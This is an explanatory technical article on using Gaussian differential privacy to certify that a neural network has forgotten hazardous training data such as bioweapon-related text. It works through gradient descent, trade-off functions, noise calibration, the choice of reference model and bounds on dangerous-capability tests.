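# Gaussian differential privacy as a certificate that a neural network has forgotten hazardous training data

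## Hazardous training data and the idea of a certificate of removal

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it. Researchers first studied it largely because privacy laws give people the right to have their data erased. Some methods come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that the changed model is nearly impossible to tell apart from one trained without those examples. Gaussian differential privacy measures how hard it is to tell two noisy outputs apart, and it expresses the strength of such a proof as a single number.

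The same kind of proof might be useful outside privacy. Large AI models train on text and biological data that could help someone make a weapon, and a developer who discovers such material after training would like to show that the model no longer retains it. However, the best-developed certificates apply to simple statistical models, not to the deep neural networks that raise this concern.

### How examples shape a model's parameters

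A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each training example has a loss, a number that grows as the model's output for that example gets worse. For a language model, the loss measures how poorly the model predicted the next word or piece of a word. The average loss over all the examples is a function of the parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make it low.

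The standard way of looking is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. At every step the training program computes it and moves the parameters a short way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Programs that train large models compute the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time, which makes the path more erratic but doesn't change the idea.

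Suppose a model has a single parameter w, the training records are the numbers 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on a record x is ½(w − x)². The slope of the average loss is then w − 4, because 4 is the mean of the records. Starting from w = 0 with step size η = 0.5, gradient descent moves w to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. If the owner of the data then deletes the 9 from the disk, w stays at 4, although training on 1 and 2 alone would have led to 1.5. The deleted record contributed to the slope at every step, and the final value of w does not show which part of the movement came from it.

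Real models pose the same problem at a much larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and every document made small changes to the same set of parameters. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) starts from the observation that a record can be deleted from storage while its influence on the model remains. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), uses "data deletion" only for removing a source record and treats removing its influence as a separate task.

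### What counts as hazardous

The usual example of hazardous training data is biological. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a language model that lacked knowledge close to what a maker of biological weapons would need, on topics such as dual-use virology, the genetic engineering of viruses and the enhancement of potential pandemic pathogens. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. Their stricter filter removed every training document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A looser version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96 per cent. In practice, the filter determined which documents counted as hazardous, and many of them must be harmless because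 the team chose to err on the side of removing too much.

Hazardous training data can include proteins and genomes as well as text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite two biological models whose developers excluded viral data. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi), and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. For their own experiments, the researchers defined six nested sets of proteins to exclude, each a defensible definition of the hazardous data. The widest set contains all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest contains only influenza A proteins.

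No definition of hazardous training data will separate it cleanly from benign data, because the knowledge is dual-use. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) gives the standard example: the facts behind vaccine development also make biological threats easier to create, and the hazardous and benign material share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure.

Developers already filter hazardous data out before training. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent. OpenAI's model card for an open-weights model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), also reports filtering for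 hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Unlearning is for cases where a model has already learned from hazardous data, either because the filter missed it or because experts had not yet recognised that kind of data as dangerous.

### Why a good test score is weak evidence

Suppose such a developer applies an unlearning method, and the model then fails a set of questions about pathogens. The score alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or still has the knowledge in a form that is easy to recover.

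Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the last possibility in *SoK*, a review of methods for making models forget. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing one class with pictures altered to be hard to learn from. They then applied several unlearning methods to remove whatever the models had still learned about that class, and the methods worked by the ordinary accuracy measure. But when the researchers tried to recover the class by making small changes to the parameters, the models produced by every method except fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) behaved quite differently from a model retrained without the data, and the researchers called this forgetting "shallow".

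These were small image models, and the details of the result may not carry over to language models, but the pattern does. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques for making open models resistant to tampering. This is the central difficulty for a model with public weights, because anyone can modify a copy and released copies can't be recalled.

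A certificate of removal would prove that the unlearned model is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without the hazardous data. This proof would cover every question and every later modification, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, because any procedure that could extract the data's influence from one model but not the other would tell the two apart. A test covers only the questions its makers thought of, but it measures the hazardous ability itself.

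### The model to compare with

The training examples to be removed form the forget set, and all the others form the retain set. Exact retraining discards the old model and trains a new one from scratch on the retain set. Nobody can dispute the result, because the forget set had no influence on the new parameters, but the developer must repeat the full training run. Finding the documents to remove takes far less computation. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation that training used.

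Approximate unlearning avoids retraining from scratch by adjusting the old parameters, for instance with a computed step towards where retraining would have ended or with further training on the retain set. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, describe its aim as statistical closeness to the retrained model, whereas exact unlearning requires equality.

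Training is random because the starting values and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. Equality must therefore be judged between two distributions, the probabilities with which each procedure produces each possible model. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning as equality of these distributions and state that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not qualify. A certificate compares the unlearned model's distribution with that of a reference model, which is trained without the forget set and then given the same noise or the same final steps as the unlearned model.

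Xu and colleagues warn that a fact or capability may come from records nobody has identified, and that a forget set chosen because it is easy to assemble can omit some of them. This matters a great deal for hazardous data because a certificate covers only the records in the forget set.

### Why removal needs noise

It is not enough for the unlearned parameters to lie very close to the retrained ones. Kuang and Xia illustrate this with an example from Guo and colleagues (2020). The model is a linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature of a record by a coefficient and adding up the products. One coefficient is exactly zero when the model is trained without a certain record. After an approximate removal of that record, the coefficient can be small but not zero.

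Suppose a rare word occurs in only one document and the regression penalizes large coefficients. Without the document, the penalty keeps the word's coefficient at zero. Training on the document moves the coefficient to, say, 0.2, and an approximate update later brings it back to 0.0003. This is very close to the value it would have had without the document, but because it isn't exactly zero, anyone who sees it and knows how the regression works can conclude that the document was in the training data.

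The developer can hide the trace by adding noise. If they add a random number with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the coefficient, and do the same in the reference model, then both values are nonzero and the leftover gap is only 0.03 times the noise's standard deviation. An observer can do little better than guess which model is which. But noise also makes the predictions less accurate, and a larger gap needs more noise, so a certificate first requires a proven upper limit on the gap.

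### The inequality borrowed from differential privacy

Differential privacy defines "little better than guess" precisely. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe its purpose as learning nothing about an individual while learning useful things about a population. A medical study may find that smoking causes cancer, which may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but it would have reached the same finding without that smoker's record.

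Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, state the usual definition as follows. Let M be a randomised algorithm, and let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in the record of one person. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every event E,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

An event is any set of possible outputs, such as "the coefficient is above 0.01". The probability of any event on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus δ. If ε (epsilon) is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so replacing one person's record can raise an event's probability by up to roughly a tenth, before adding δ. The δ (delta) is normally tiny and allows for rare events whose probabilities differ by more than that factor. Either dataset can be S, so the bound holds in both directions.

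The parameters ε and δ also limit how well someone can tell from the output which of the two datasets was used. According to Dong and colleagues' bound, the rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. If the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent and δ is negligible, the limit is 5.5 per cent for ε = 0.1 and 13.6 per cent for ε = 1.

Unlearning takes over the inequality and changes what stands on its two sides. Write P for the distribution of the unlearned model and Q for that of the retrained one. The requirement, as Kuang and Xia set it out, is that for every event E

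P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ

Differential privacy compares the results of running one algorithm on two datasets. A certificate of removal compares two procedures, one that trains on everything and then unlearns the forget set, and one that never has the forget set at all. The original training does not have to be differentially private, so the developer doesn't need to plan for deletion before anyone asks for it. The certificate is a proved pair of numbers, called an (ε, δ) guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues note that exact unlearning is the case in which both numbers are zero. Gaussian differential privacy replaces the two numbers with one, mu.

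### The shape of the loss

To choose the noise, the developer needs an upper bound on the distance between the unlearned and the retrained parameters, and must find it without retraining. The best-developed proofs derive this bound from the shape of the loss.

A function of one variable is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. The functions w² and |w| are convex, unlike sin w. A twice-differentiable function is convex if and only if its second derivative is never negative.

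A strongly convex loss function curves upward by at least some fixed amount m > 0 everywhere, so it has exactly one minimum. For example, w² has second derivative 2, so m = 2. The function w⁴ is convex but not strongly convex, because its second derivative, 12w², is zero at w = 0. A function that is only convex may have no minimum at all, as with e^w, which keeps falling as w decreases.

Smoothness limits the curvature from above. A function is smooth with constant M if its slope changes by at most M times the distance moved. For example, w² is smooth with M = 2. The slope of |w| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the curvature of w⁴ grows without limit, so neither is smooth. A smooth function need not be convex, since sin w is smooth with M = 1. With many parameters, strong convexity and smoothness together require the curvature, given by the matrix of second derivatives, to be between m and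 M in every direction. Some earlier proofs assume both conditions for the loss of every example. Pandey and colleagues, who relax these assumptions, argue that the two cannot hold together with fixed constants when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of records. The loss in the example with the records 1, 2 and 9 has m = M = 1, and gradient descent with a suitable step length reaches the mean from any starting point.

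A deep network passes its input through several layers, so the parameters of one layer multiply those of the next. This makes the loss non-convex even in a toy version with two parameters a and b and the loss (ab − 1)². The loss is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 at their midpoint, a = b = 0, where a convex function with those two values could not be above 0.

When the training loss has several low points, removing a few examples might send training to a different one, and the simple limits on distance no longer apply. This raises the question of whether anyone can still prove a certificate of removal for a deep network with little enough noise that the model remains useful. Such a certificate also might not show that the danger is gone, because the reference model has learned from everything in the retain set, including the virology that vaccine researchers need. If that data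 is enough to acquire the hazardous ability, the unlearned model can still have it even when the certificate is correct.

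## Gaussian differential privacy: how hard two outputs are to tell apart

Dong and colleagues start with an observer who sees one output of a randomised algorithm and has to decide which of two datasets, differing in a single record, was the input. P is the distribution of outputs when the record is in the data, and Q is the distribution when it is absent. The observer knows both distributions exactly, but not which one produced the output.

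The observer can make a false alarm, by deciding that the record was in the data when it was not, or a miss, by deciding that it was absent when it was there. Either error is easy to avoid alone. An observer who never reports the record has no false alarms but misses it whenever it is there. An observer who ignores the output and reports the record at random 5 per cent of the time has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 95 per cent. The question is how much an observer can improve on this by using the output.

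For each false-alarm rate α, the trade-off function f(α) is the lowest miss rate that any test can reach with a false-alarm rate of at most α. If P and Q are identical, f(α) = 1 − α, which is the line that random guessing achieves. The easier P and Q are to tell apart, the further the curve falls below that line.

"Any test" includes tests that would take unlimited computing power. The minimum can still be found, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best test. That test compares how probable the output is under P and under Q, and reports the record as present when the ratio exceeds some threshold.

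### The curve for two normal distributions

A whole curve is awkward to report, so Dong and colleagues use a family of curves, each described by a single number. Let Q be the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let P be the same distribution shifted to mean μ. The observer receives one number x, drawn from either P or Q.

The ratio of the two densities at x is e^(μx − μ²/2), which rises with x. The best test therefore reports P whenever x is above some threshold t. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is Φ(t − μ). Setting the false-alarm rate equal to α gives t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and the trade-off function follows:

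G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 1.645. If μ = 1, the miss rate is Φ(0.645), or about 74 per cent. The table gives the miss rate for other values of μ, and two more ways to interpret μ.

| μ | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Both error rates, when equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 1.3% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 3.4% | 40% |
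| 1 | 74% | 9.2% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 37% | 16% |
| 3 | 9% | 75% | 7% |

An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, the trade-off function of its outputs is at least G_μ at every α. The outputs must therefore be at least as hard to tell apart as the two bell curves, but they need not be normally distributed.

Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private. These are judgements about personal data, and no theorem establishes which μ is small enough. They also depend on how many false alarms the observer will accept. At μ = 1, an observer who accepts many gains little over guessing, but one who accuses only when very confident gains a lot in relative terms. Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculate in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*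 that the detection rate can be 9 times the false-alarm rate when the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, and 55 times when it is 0.001 per cent. Even at 55 times, the observer detects the record only about once in 1,800 attempts.

The same numbers also limit attacks that try to learn more than whether a record was present. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) interpret the false-alarm rate as an attacker's chance of success before seeing the output, and the detection rate as an upper limit on that chance afterwards. If an attacker had a 1 per cent chance of guessing a hidden detail of a record, seeing an output with μ = 1 could raise that chance to at most 9.2 per cent.

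### How noise determines mu

Suppose an algorithm computes a number from the data and then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The sensitivity Δ is the largest amount by which a change of one record can move the number before the noise goes in. The two possible outputs are then bell curves of equal width whose centres are at most Δ apart. Measured in units of σ, the gap is at most Δ/σ, so

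μ = Δ/σ

This procedure is called the Gaussian mechanism. For example, replacing one of 1,000 values that all lie between 0 and 1 moves their average by at most 0.001. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to the average then gives μ = 0.5. For the rare word in the earlier example, μ is 0.03.

The same formula holds for a model with many parameters. Let Δ be the straight-line distance between two lists of d numbers, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each number. This noise has the same spread in every direction, so we can rotate the coordinates until the two centres differ along only one axis. The other d − 1 coordinates then have the same distribution whichever dataset was used, so the observer learns nothing from them. This leaves the one-dimensional problem with a gap of Δ/σ. Pandey and colleagues call this property dimension-freeness and rely on it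 in their proofs.

The noise is more harmful when d is large. Its length is about σ√d, so it moves a model with a million parameters by about 1,000σ, even if μ is the same as for a single number.

The formula is also exact. If two datasets produce results Δ apart, the trade-off function of the noisy outputs equals G_μ, rather than only being bounded by it. The difficult part of a proof is finding Δ.

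### Processing, repetition and groups

Further processing of an output cannot increase μ. An observer who holds the original output can apply the same processing and then run any test designed for the processed output, with the same error rates. The best test on the original is therefore at least as good as the best test on the processed output. Fine-tuning a released model, compressing it and asking it questions all count as processing, provided that they don't use the original training data.

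The converse follows from a theorem David Blackwell proved in 1950. If one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false-alarm rate, then some randomised procedure turns the easier pair into the harder one. For a guarantee of μ = 0.5, this means that someone could in principle draw a single number from one of two bell curves half a unit apart, without knowing which, and turn it into an output with exactly the distribution that the corresponding dataset would produce. Even if a released model contains billions of parameters, they therefore provide no more evidence about which dataset produced it than that one number would.

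Repeated computations on the same data add up by Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose an algorithm releases two outputs, each with fresh noise, and their guarantees are μ₁ and μ₂. Plot the pair of outputs as a point in a plane. The two possible centres are μ₁ apart along one axis and μ₂ along the other, so the distance between them is √(μ₁² + μ₂²). For T outputs,

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²)

A hundred steps with μ = 0.1 each therefore give a total of μ = 1, not 10. Dong and colleagues prove that the rule also holds when each computation uses the results of earlier ones, as in gradient descent.

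This rule, known as composition, assumes that the observer sees every intermediate result. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, point out that its bound is reasonably accurate for a short run of noisy gradient descent, but grows with √T and eventually becomes too large to give a useful guarantee. An observer who sees only the final parameters may learn far less, though proving this requires knowing more about the loss.

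If changing one record gives μ, changing k records gives at most kμ. We can get from the first dataset to the last by changing one record at a time, and each of the k changes moves the centre of the output by at most Δ. In the worst case, they all move it in the same direction. A guarantee of μ = 0.1 for one record thus weakens to μ = 1 for ten and μ = 3 for thirty, which matters for any large set of hazardous documents. Repeated computations weaken the guarantee less because each one adds its own noise, whereas k records can all shift a single output in the same direction, with only one draw of noise to mask the shift.

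### Why the normal distribution keeps appearing

Dong and colleagues also prove a central limit theorem for algorithms that combine many computations, each of which reveals very little. The trade-off function of the whole algorithm approaches G_μ for some μ, whatever kind of noise the computations use. In one of their examples, ten computations each satisfy a guarantee with ε of about 0.32 and δ = 0, and their combined trade-off function differs from G₁ by less than 0.013 at every point.

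The theorem requires that each computation's contribution shrink towards zero as the number of computations grows, and that none dominate. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) shows that the possible limits of many nearly perfectly private computations form a wider family that includes the Gaussian curve, and works out some of the others. For example, a non-Gaussian limit can arise when each of T steps has a one-in-T chance of revealing a lot, rather than always revealing a little. The basic theorem also excludes computations that can fail outright with some small probability δ, which Dong and colleagues handle by adding a separate term for the accumulated chance of failure.

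A limit theorem describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, but training stops after a finite number. Gomez and colleagues warn that early analyses used the limit as an approximation, which could make training look more private than it was. They instead compute the trade-off curve numerically for the actual number of steps and take the smallest μ for which G_μ stays below the curve everywhere. The resulting μ is a true upper bound, which a certificate needs.

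### Converting mu into epsilon and delta

Most published guarantees use ε and δ, and the conversion from μ is exact. For a chosen ε, δ has to cover the largest possible value of P(E) − e^ε · Q(E) over all events E. With the two bell curves, the worst event contains every x at which the density of P is more than e^ε times that of Q, which is every x above ε/μ + μ/2. Inserting the probabilities of that event gives

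δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if and only if it satisfies the (ε, δ) guarantee from this formula for every ε ≥ 0.

When μ = 1 and ε = 1, the worst event is x > 1.5, which has probability 0.309 under P and 0.067 under Q, so δ = 0.309 − 2.718 × 0.067, or about 0.13. By the usual standards this δ is far too large, since it would permit an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset 13 per cent of the time. To reduce δ to 10⁻⁵ while μ stays at 1, ε has to rise to about 4.4. To reach the same δ with ε = 1, μ must fall to about 0.27, according to the conversion table in Gomez and colleagues. The noise must then be about 3.7 times the sensitivity, whereas at μ = 1 the two are equal.

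Older work often used more noise than this. The classical formula, which holds for ε below 1, is σ = Δ√(2 log(1.25/δ))/ε, which gives about 4.8Δ for ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, traced the excess to two approximations in the classical proof and replaced them with the exact condition, which is the formula above with μ = Δ/σ. In their experiments this cut the noise variance by at least a third without weakening the privacy guarantee. The classical formula is worst for very small ε, where its noise grows without limit even though σ = Δ/(2δ) is already enough for ε = 0.

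Since regulators and researchers have more experience with ε than with μ, Kulynych and Honkela looked for values of μ that give the same protection as a given ε with δ = 0. The matching μ depends on the false-alarm rate. For ε = 1, it is 0.40 at a rate of 1 per cent and 0.23 at 0.001 per cent. They recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, or ε/3 where very improbable events can be ignored.

### What one pair or a Rényi bound leaves out

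Together, the (ε, δ) pairs contain the same information as the curve G_μ, but a single pair contains less. On a graph of the trade-off function, a pair appears as a straight line and its mirror image, each of which touches the curve at one false-alarm rate and lies below it everywhere else. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) plots these lines with the curve for Gaussian noise and ε = 1.

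The pair (1, 0.13) touches the μ = 1 curve at a false-alarm rate of 6.7 per cent, where both allow a detection rate of 31 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the pair allows 13 per cent detection, but the curve allows only 1.8 per cent. When δ is tiny, the pair and the curve touch at a very low false-alarm rate. The pair (1, 10⁻⁵) touches the μ = 0.27 curve at a false-alarm rate of about 0.006 per cent, but at 5 per cent the pair allows 13.6 per cent detection and the curve about 8.5 per cent.

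The gap can be much wider for larger ε. Gomez and colleagues examined the settings another team had used to train a 40-layer image classifier with noise, under a reported guarantee of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Someone who knows only those two values can't rule out an attack with a 99.95 per cent detection rate at 10 per cent false alarms. Under the full analysis, the limit is 61 per cent, and μ = 1.57 describes the whole trade-off curve between detection and false alarms almost perfectly.

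Converting an (ε, δ) guarantee into a μ can be impossible. An algorithm that publishes its data with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise outputs nothing, satisfies (ε, 10⁻⁵) for every ε. It does not satisfy Gaussian differential privacy for any finite μ, because an observer who reports the record only when it is published detects it once in 100,000 runs and never raises a false alarm. G_μ allows no detections without false alarms. A proof of only one (ε, δ) pair with δ > 0 therefore yields no μ unless it also shows where the randomness comes from. A conversion exists when δ = 0, but it is poor. For example, ε = 1 gives μ = 1.23.

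Many proofs about noisy training use Rényi divergence instead. The Rényi divergence of order a > 1 from P to Q is log E_P[(p/q)^(a−1)]/(a − 1), where p and q are their densities and E_P is the average over outputs drawn from P. For two bell curves μ apart, it equals aμ²/2, so a bound on μ gives a bound at every order. Rényi bounds are popular because they add up over successive computations.

Rényi bounds don't determine the trade-off function, even when they hold at every order. Dong and colleagues show this with two biased coins. In the case that corresponds to μ = 1, one coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent. An observer who sees one toss, with either coin equally likely, can identify the coin 73 per cent of the time. With one draw from either of two bell curves one unit apart, the best possible accuracy is 69 per cent. The coins are therefore easier to tell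 apart, even though the Rényi divergence between them is no larger than that between the bell curves at every order. A Rényi bound of aμ²/2 is thus weaker than a guarantee of μ, and Bok and colleagues call the Rényi framework inherently lossy.

Gomez and colleagues measured these losses by how far the true trade-off curve would have to shift before it offered no more protection than the reported one. For the image classifier's training, the shift was 0.1 per cent with μ, 21.7 per cent with one (ε, δ) pair and 20.8 per cent with the Rényi bounds at all orders. The advantage of μ depends on the type of noise. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, the shift was slightly larger with μ (3.7 per cent) than with ε alone (3.4 per cent).

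This loss matters little if a developer adds Gaussian noise once and says so, because the sensitivity and σ give μ directly, and anyone can also recover μ from one correctly calculated (ε, δ) pair. The loss matters more when people compare guarantees that use different values of δ. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ gives more protection than with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, despite its larger ε. The loss also matters when a proof tracks noise through many training steps and the result determines how much noise to add. Because σ = Δ/μ, an analysis that overstates μ by a factor of two makes the developer add twice as much noise as the guarantee requires.

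## What a Gaussian certificate of removal promises

Pandey and colleagues use the curve G_μ to define certified removal. Take one set of training data and one forget set. Let P_un be the distribution of the unlearned model and P_ref that of the reference model, and let T(P, Q) be the trade-off function for an observer who must decide whether a model came from P or from Q. A method is Gaussian certifiable for up to k deleted records if, with high probability over the training data, every forget set of at most k records satisfies

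T(P_ref, P_un)(α) ≥ G_μ(α) and T(P_un, P_ref)(α) ≥ G_μ(α)

for every false-alarm rate α. The bound holds even for an observer who has all the parameters.

### The conditions in the definition

Both distributions are defined for the same training data, and in Pandey and colleagues' setting the noise added at the end is the only randomness. The guarantee therefore holds even if the observer knows every training record, including the forget set, and everything about the method except the noise drawn. This suits hazardous data because the documents are often public and an attacker may have copies.

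The bound has to hold for every forget set of up to k records, because a developer picks hazardous documents for their content, and these may be the documents whose removal changes the model most. A bound that held only for randomly chosen forget sets would not cover that case.

The phrase "with high probability over the training data" means that the proof can fail on some data sets, for instance because some records have extreme values. For a regression with yes-or-no outcomes, 1,000 records and 1,000 parameters, the chance of such a data set is about 8 in a billion by Pandey and colleagues' formula. This failure differs from the kind δ measures because it depends on the data set, so drawing new noise does not help. The figure also assumes that the records are independent draws from one well-behaved distribution, which is doubtful for web text, where many documents copy each other. In their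 experiments with logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes), Kuang and Xia calculated the necessary constants from the data they had.

Requiring the bound in both directions adds nothing when the curve is G_μ. Swapping the two distributions swaps the two error rates, which reflects the trade-off function in the diagonal, and G_μ is symmetric about the diagonal. With ε and δ, the two directions are separate conditions. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) requires only that no event be much more probable after unlearning than after retraining. It allows an observer to become very confident that the developer did retrain. The direction it does require is also the one that matters for safety, since it is not a problem if the unlearned model is less dangerous than the reference.

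A certificate of removal allows the original model to memorise its training data word for word, whereas training that model with differential privacy would limit the influence of every record. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, describe this as treating the forget set as private and the retain set as public. The certificate therefore does not protect the retained records, and it does not apply to copies of the original model already in circulation.

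### Which model to compare with

The definition does not specify the reference model, and researchers have chosen different ones. The simplest choice is the retrained model itself. Pandey and colleagues instead run their whole unlearning procedure on the retrained model with nothing to delete. The procedure takes one calculated step towards the minimum of the loss and then adds noise. The retrained model is already at the minimum, so the step does not change it, and the reference is the retrained model plus noise. Koloskova and colleagues' definition is the most permissive. It requires only that some algorithm that never uses the forget set could produce output that is hard to distinguish from the unlearned model.

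The choice matters even in the earlier example with records 1, 2 and 9. The original model is their mean, 4, and retraining without the 9 gives 1.5. Suppose an approximate update moves the parameter from 4 to 1.6. The table shows the μ that three methods achieve against each reference, and "none" means an observer can always tell the method's result from the reference.

| Unlearning method | Retrained model itself | Retrained model plus the same noise | Any algorithm that never uses the 9 |
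|---|---|---|---|
| Move to 1.6, add noise with σ = 0.2 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 or less |
| Move to 1.6, add noise with σ = 100 | none | 0.001 | 0.001 or less |
| Always output 0 | none | none | 0 |

The retrained model always equals 1.5, so no noisy method can match it. Retraining is a usable reference only if the training is itself random. Adding the same noise to both the retrained and unlearned models solves this problem and gives the sensible method a reasonable μ of 0.5, but it gives a much better μ of 0.001 to the method that obscures the parameter with noise a hundred units wide.

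The method that always outputs 0 retains no information about the 9. In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) give a similar example: outputting a fixed, untrained model is a valid way to delete data, yet it fails every comparison with retraining. They count this against the older definitions. Their own definition accepts any output that is hard to distinguish from something independent of the deleted record. This is reasonable for someone who wants personal data erased, but much less useful for a developer who wants to predict how the unlearned model will behave. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) points out that the algorithm in Koloskova and colleagues' definition need not be the original training algorithm, and that its result may be very different from a retrained model.

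In their proofs, Koloskova and colleagues mostly use a more specific reference, the retrained model after the same unlearning steps. A method that always outputs 0 still passes, because it turns 1.5 into 0 just as it turns 4 into 0. Any damage from the final steps affects both models, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proves a stronger result about methods whose certificate holds for every training algorithm, with a free choice of reference. The argument uses a training algorithm that works normally unless the data contain one particular record, in which case it outputs a blank model. One deletion request starts from the normally trained model and removes the forget set. Another starts from the blank model and removes both the forget set and the special record. The same data remain in both cases, so the reference is the same. Both results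 must be close to it, and are therefore at most 2μ apart in Gaussian terms. Starting from the trained model therefore gives the method almost no advantage. Gunn describes such methods as "re-training in disguise" and warns against relying on a certificate without also analysing accuracy.

Researchers therefore need a separate measure of accuracy. Without one, Pandey and colleagues note, an algorithm could output pure noise and achieve perfect privacy. They measure the average absolute difference in loss, on a new record, between the unlearned model and the retrained model without noise. The retrained model has to be noiseless because noise would otherwise degrade both models equally. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, likewise caution that the guarantee "certifies indistinguishability, but not high utility".

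### From a certificate to a danger test

A certificate limits how differently the two models can behave on a test of dangerous abilities, even though it contains no information about pathogens or weapons. Suppose the test classifies each model as either dangerous (a fail) or not dangerous (a pass). Let α be the probability that the reference model fails.

An observer could use this test to guess where a model came from, by guessing "unlearned" when the model fails and "reference" when it passes. The false-alarm rate of this strategy is α. Its miss rate is the probability that the unlearned model passes, and under the certificate no strategy with that false-alarm rate can have a miss rate below G_μ(α). The unlearned model therefore fails with probability at most

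1 − G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ)

| Reference model fails | Limit at μ = 0.27 | Limit at μ = 1 | Limit at μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 39% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.24% | 1.8% | 46% |
| 1 in a million | 3.7 in a million | 87 in a million | 4.0% |

A certificate with μ = 0.27 is almost as strong as a guarantee that the unlearned model is no more dangerous than the reference, but one with μ = 3 guarantees very little unless the reference fails extremely rarely.

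With an (ε, δ) guarantee, the corresponding limit is e^ε · α + δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which Gaussian noise provides at μ = 0.27, this limit is 2.7 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent from the full curve. Dolgova and Stich apply the same argument to the event that a model's accuracy falls below some threshold. They use the probability of this event from one starting point of unlearning to bound its probability from another.

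The α in this calculation is a probability over random draws of the model, not the share of questions that one model answers correctly. The formula also holds for average scores between 0 and 1, but the limit it gives is weak. If reference models answer 25 per cent of a set of hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, which is what guessing among four options achieves, the limit on the unlearned models' average is 34 per cent at μ = 0.27 and 63 per cent at μ = 1. The certificate is most informative about things that the reference model almost never does, such as scoring above a suitably chosen threshold. If the reference scores above 30 per cent only once in a million draws, the unlearned model does so at most 87 times in a million at μ = 1.

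The developer still has to estimate α, but the reference model has normally not been trained, because the point of approximate unlearning is to avoid retraining. If training is deterministic, one retrained model is enough, and the developer can add fresh noise to it for each draw. About 300 draws without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that α is below 1 per cent. If training is random, every draw needs its own training run. In practice, the developer would probably have to estimate α from smaller models trained on filtered data, and this estimate could be less reliable than the certificate.

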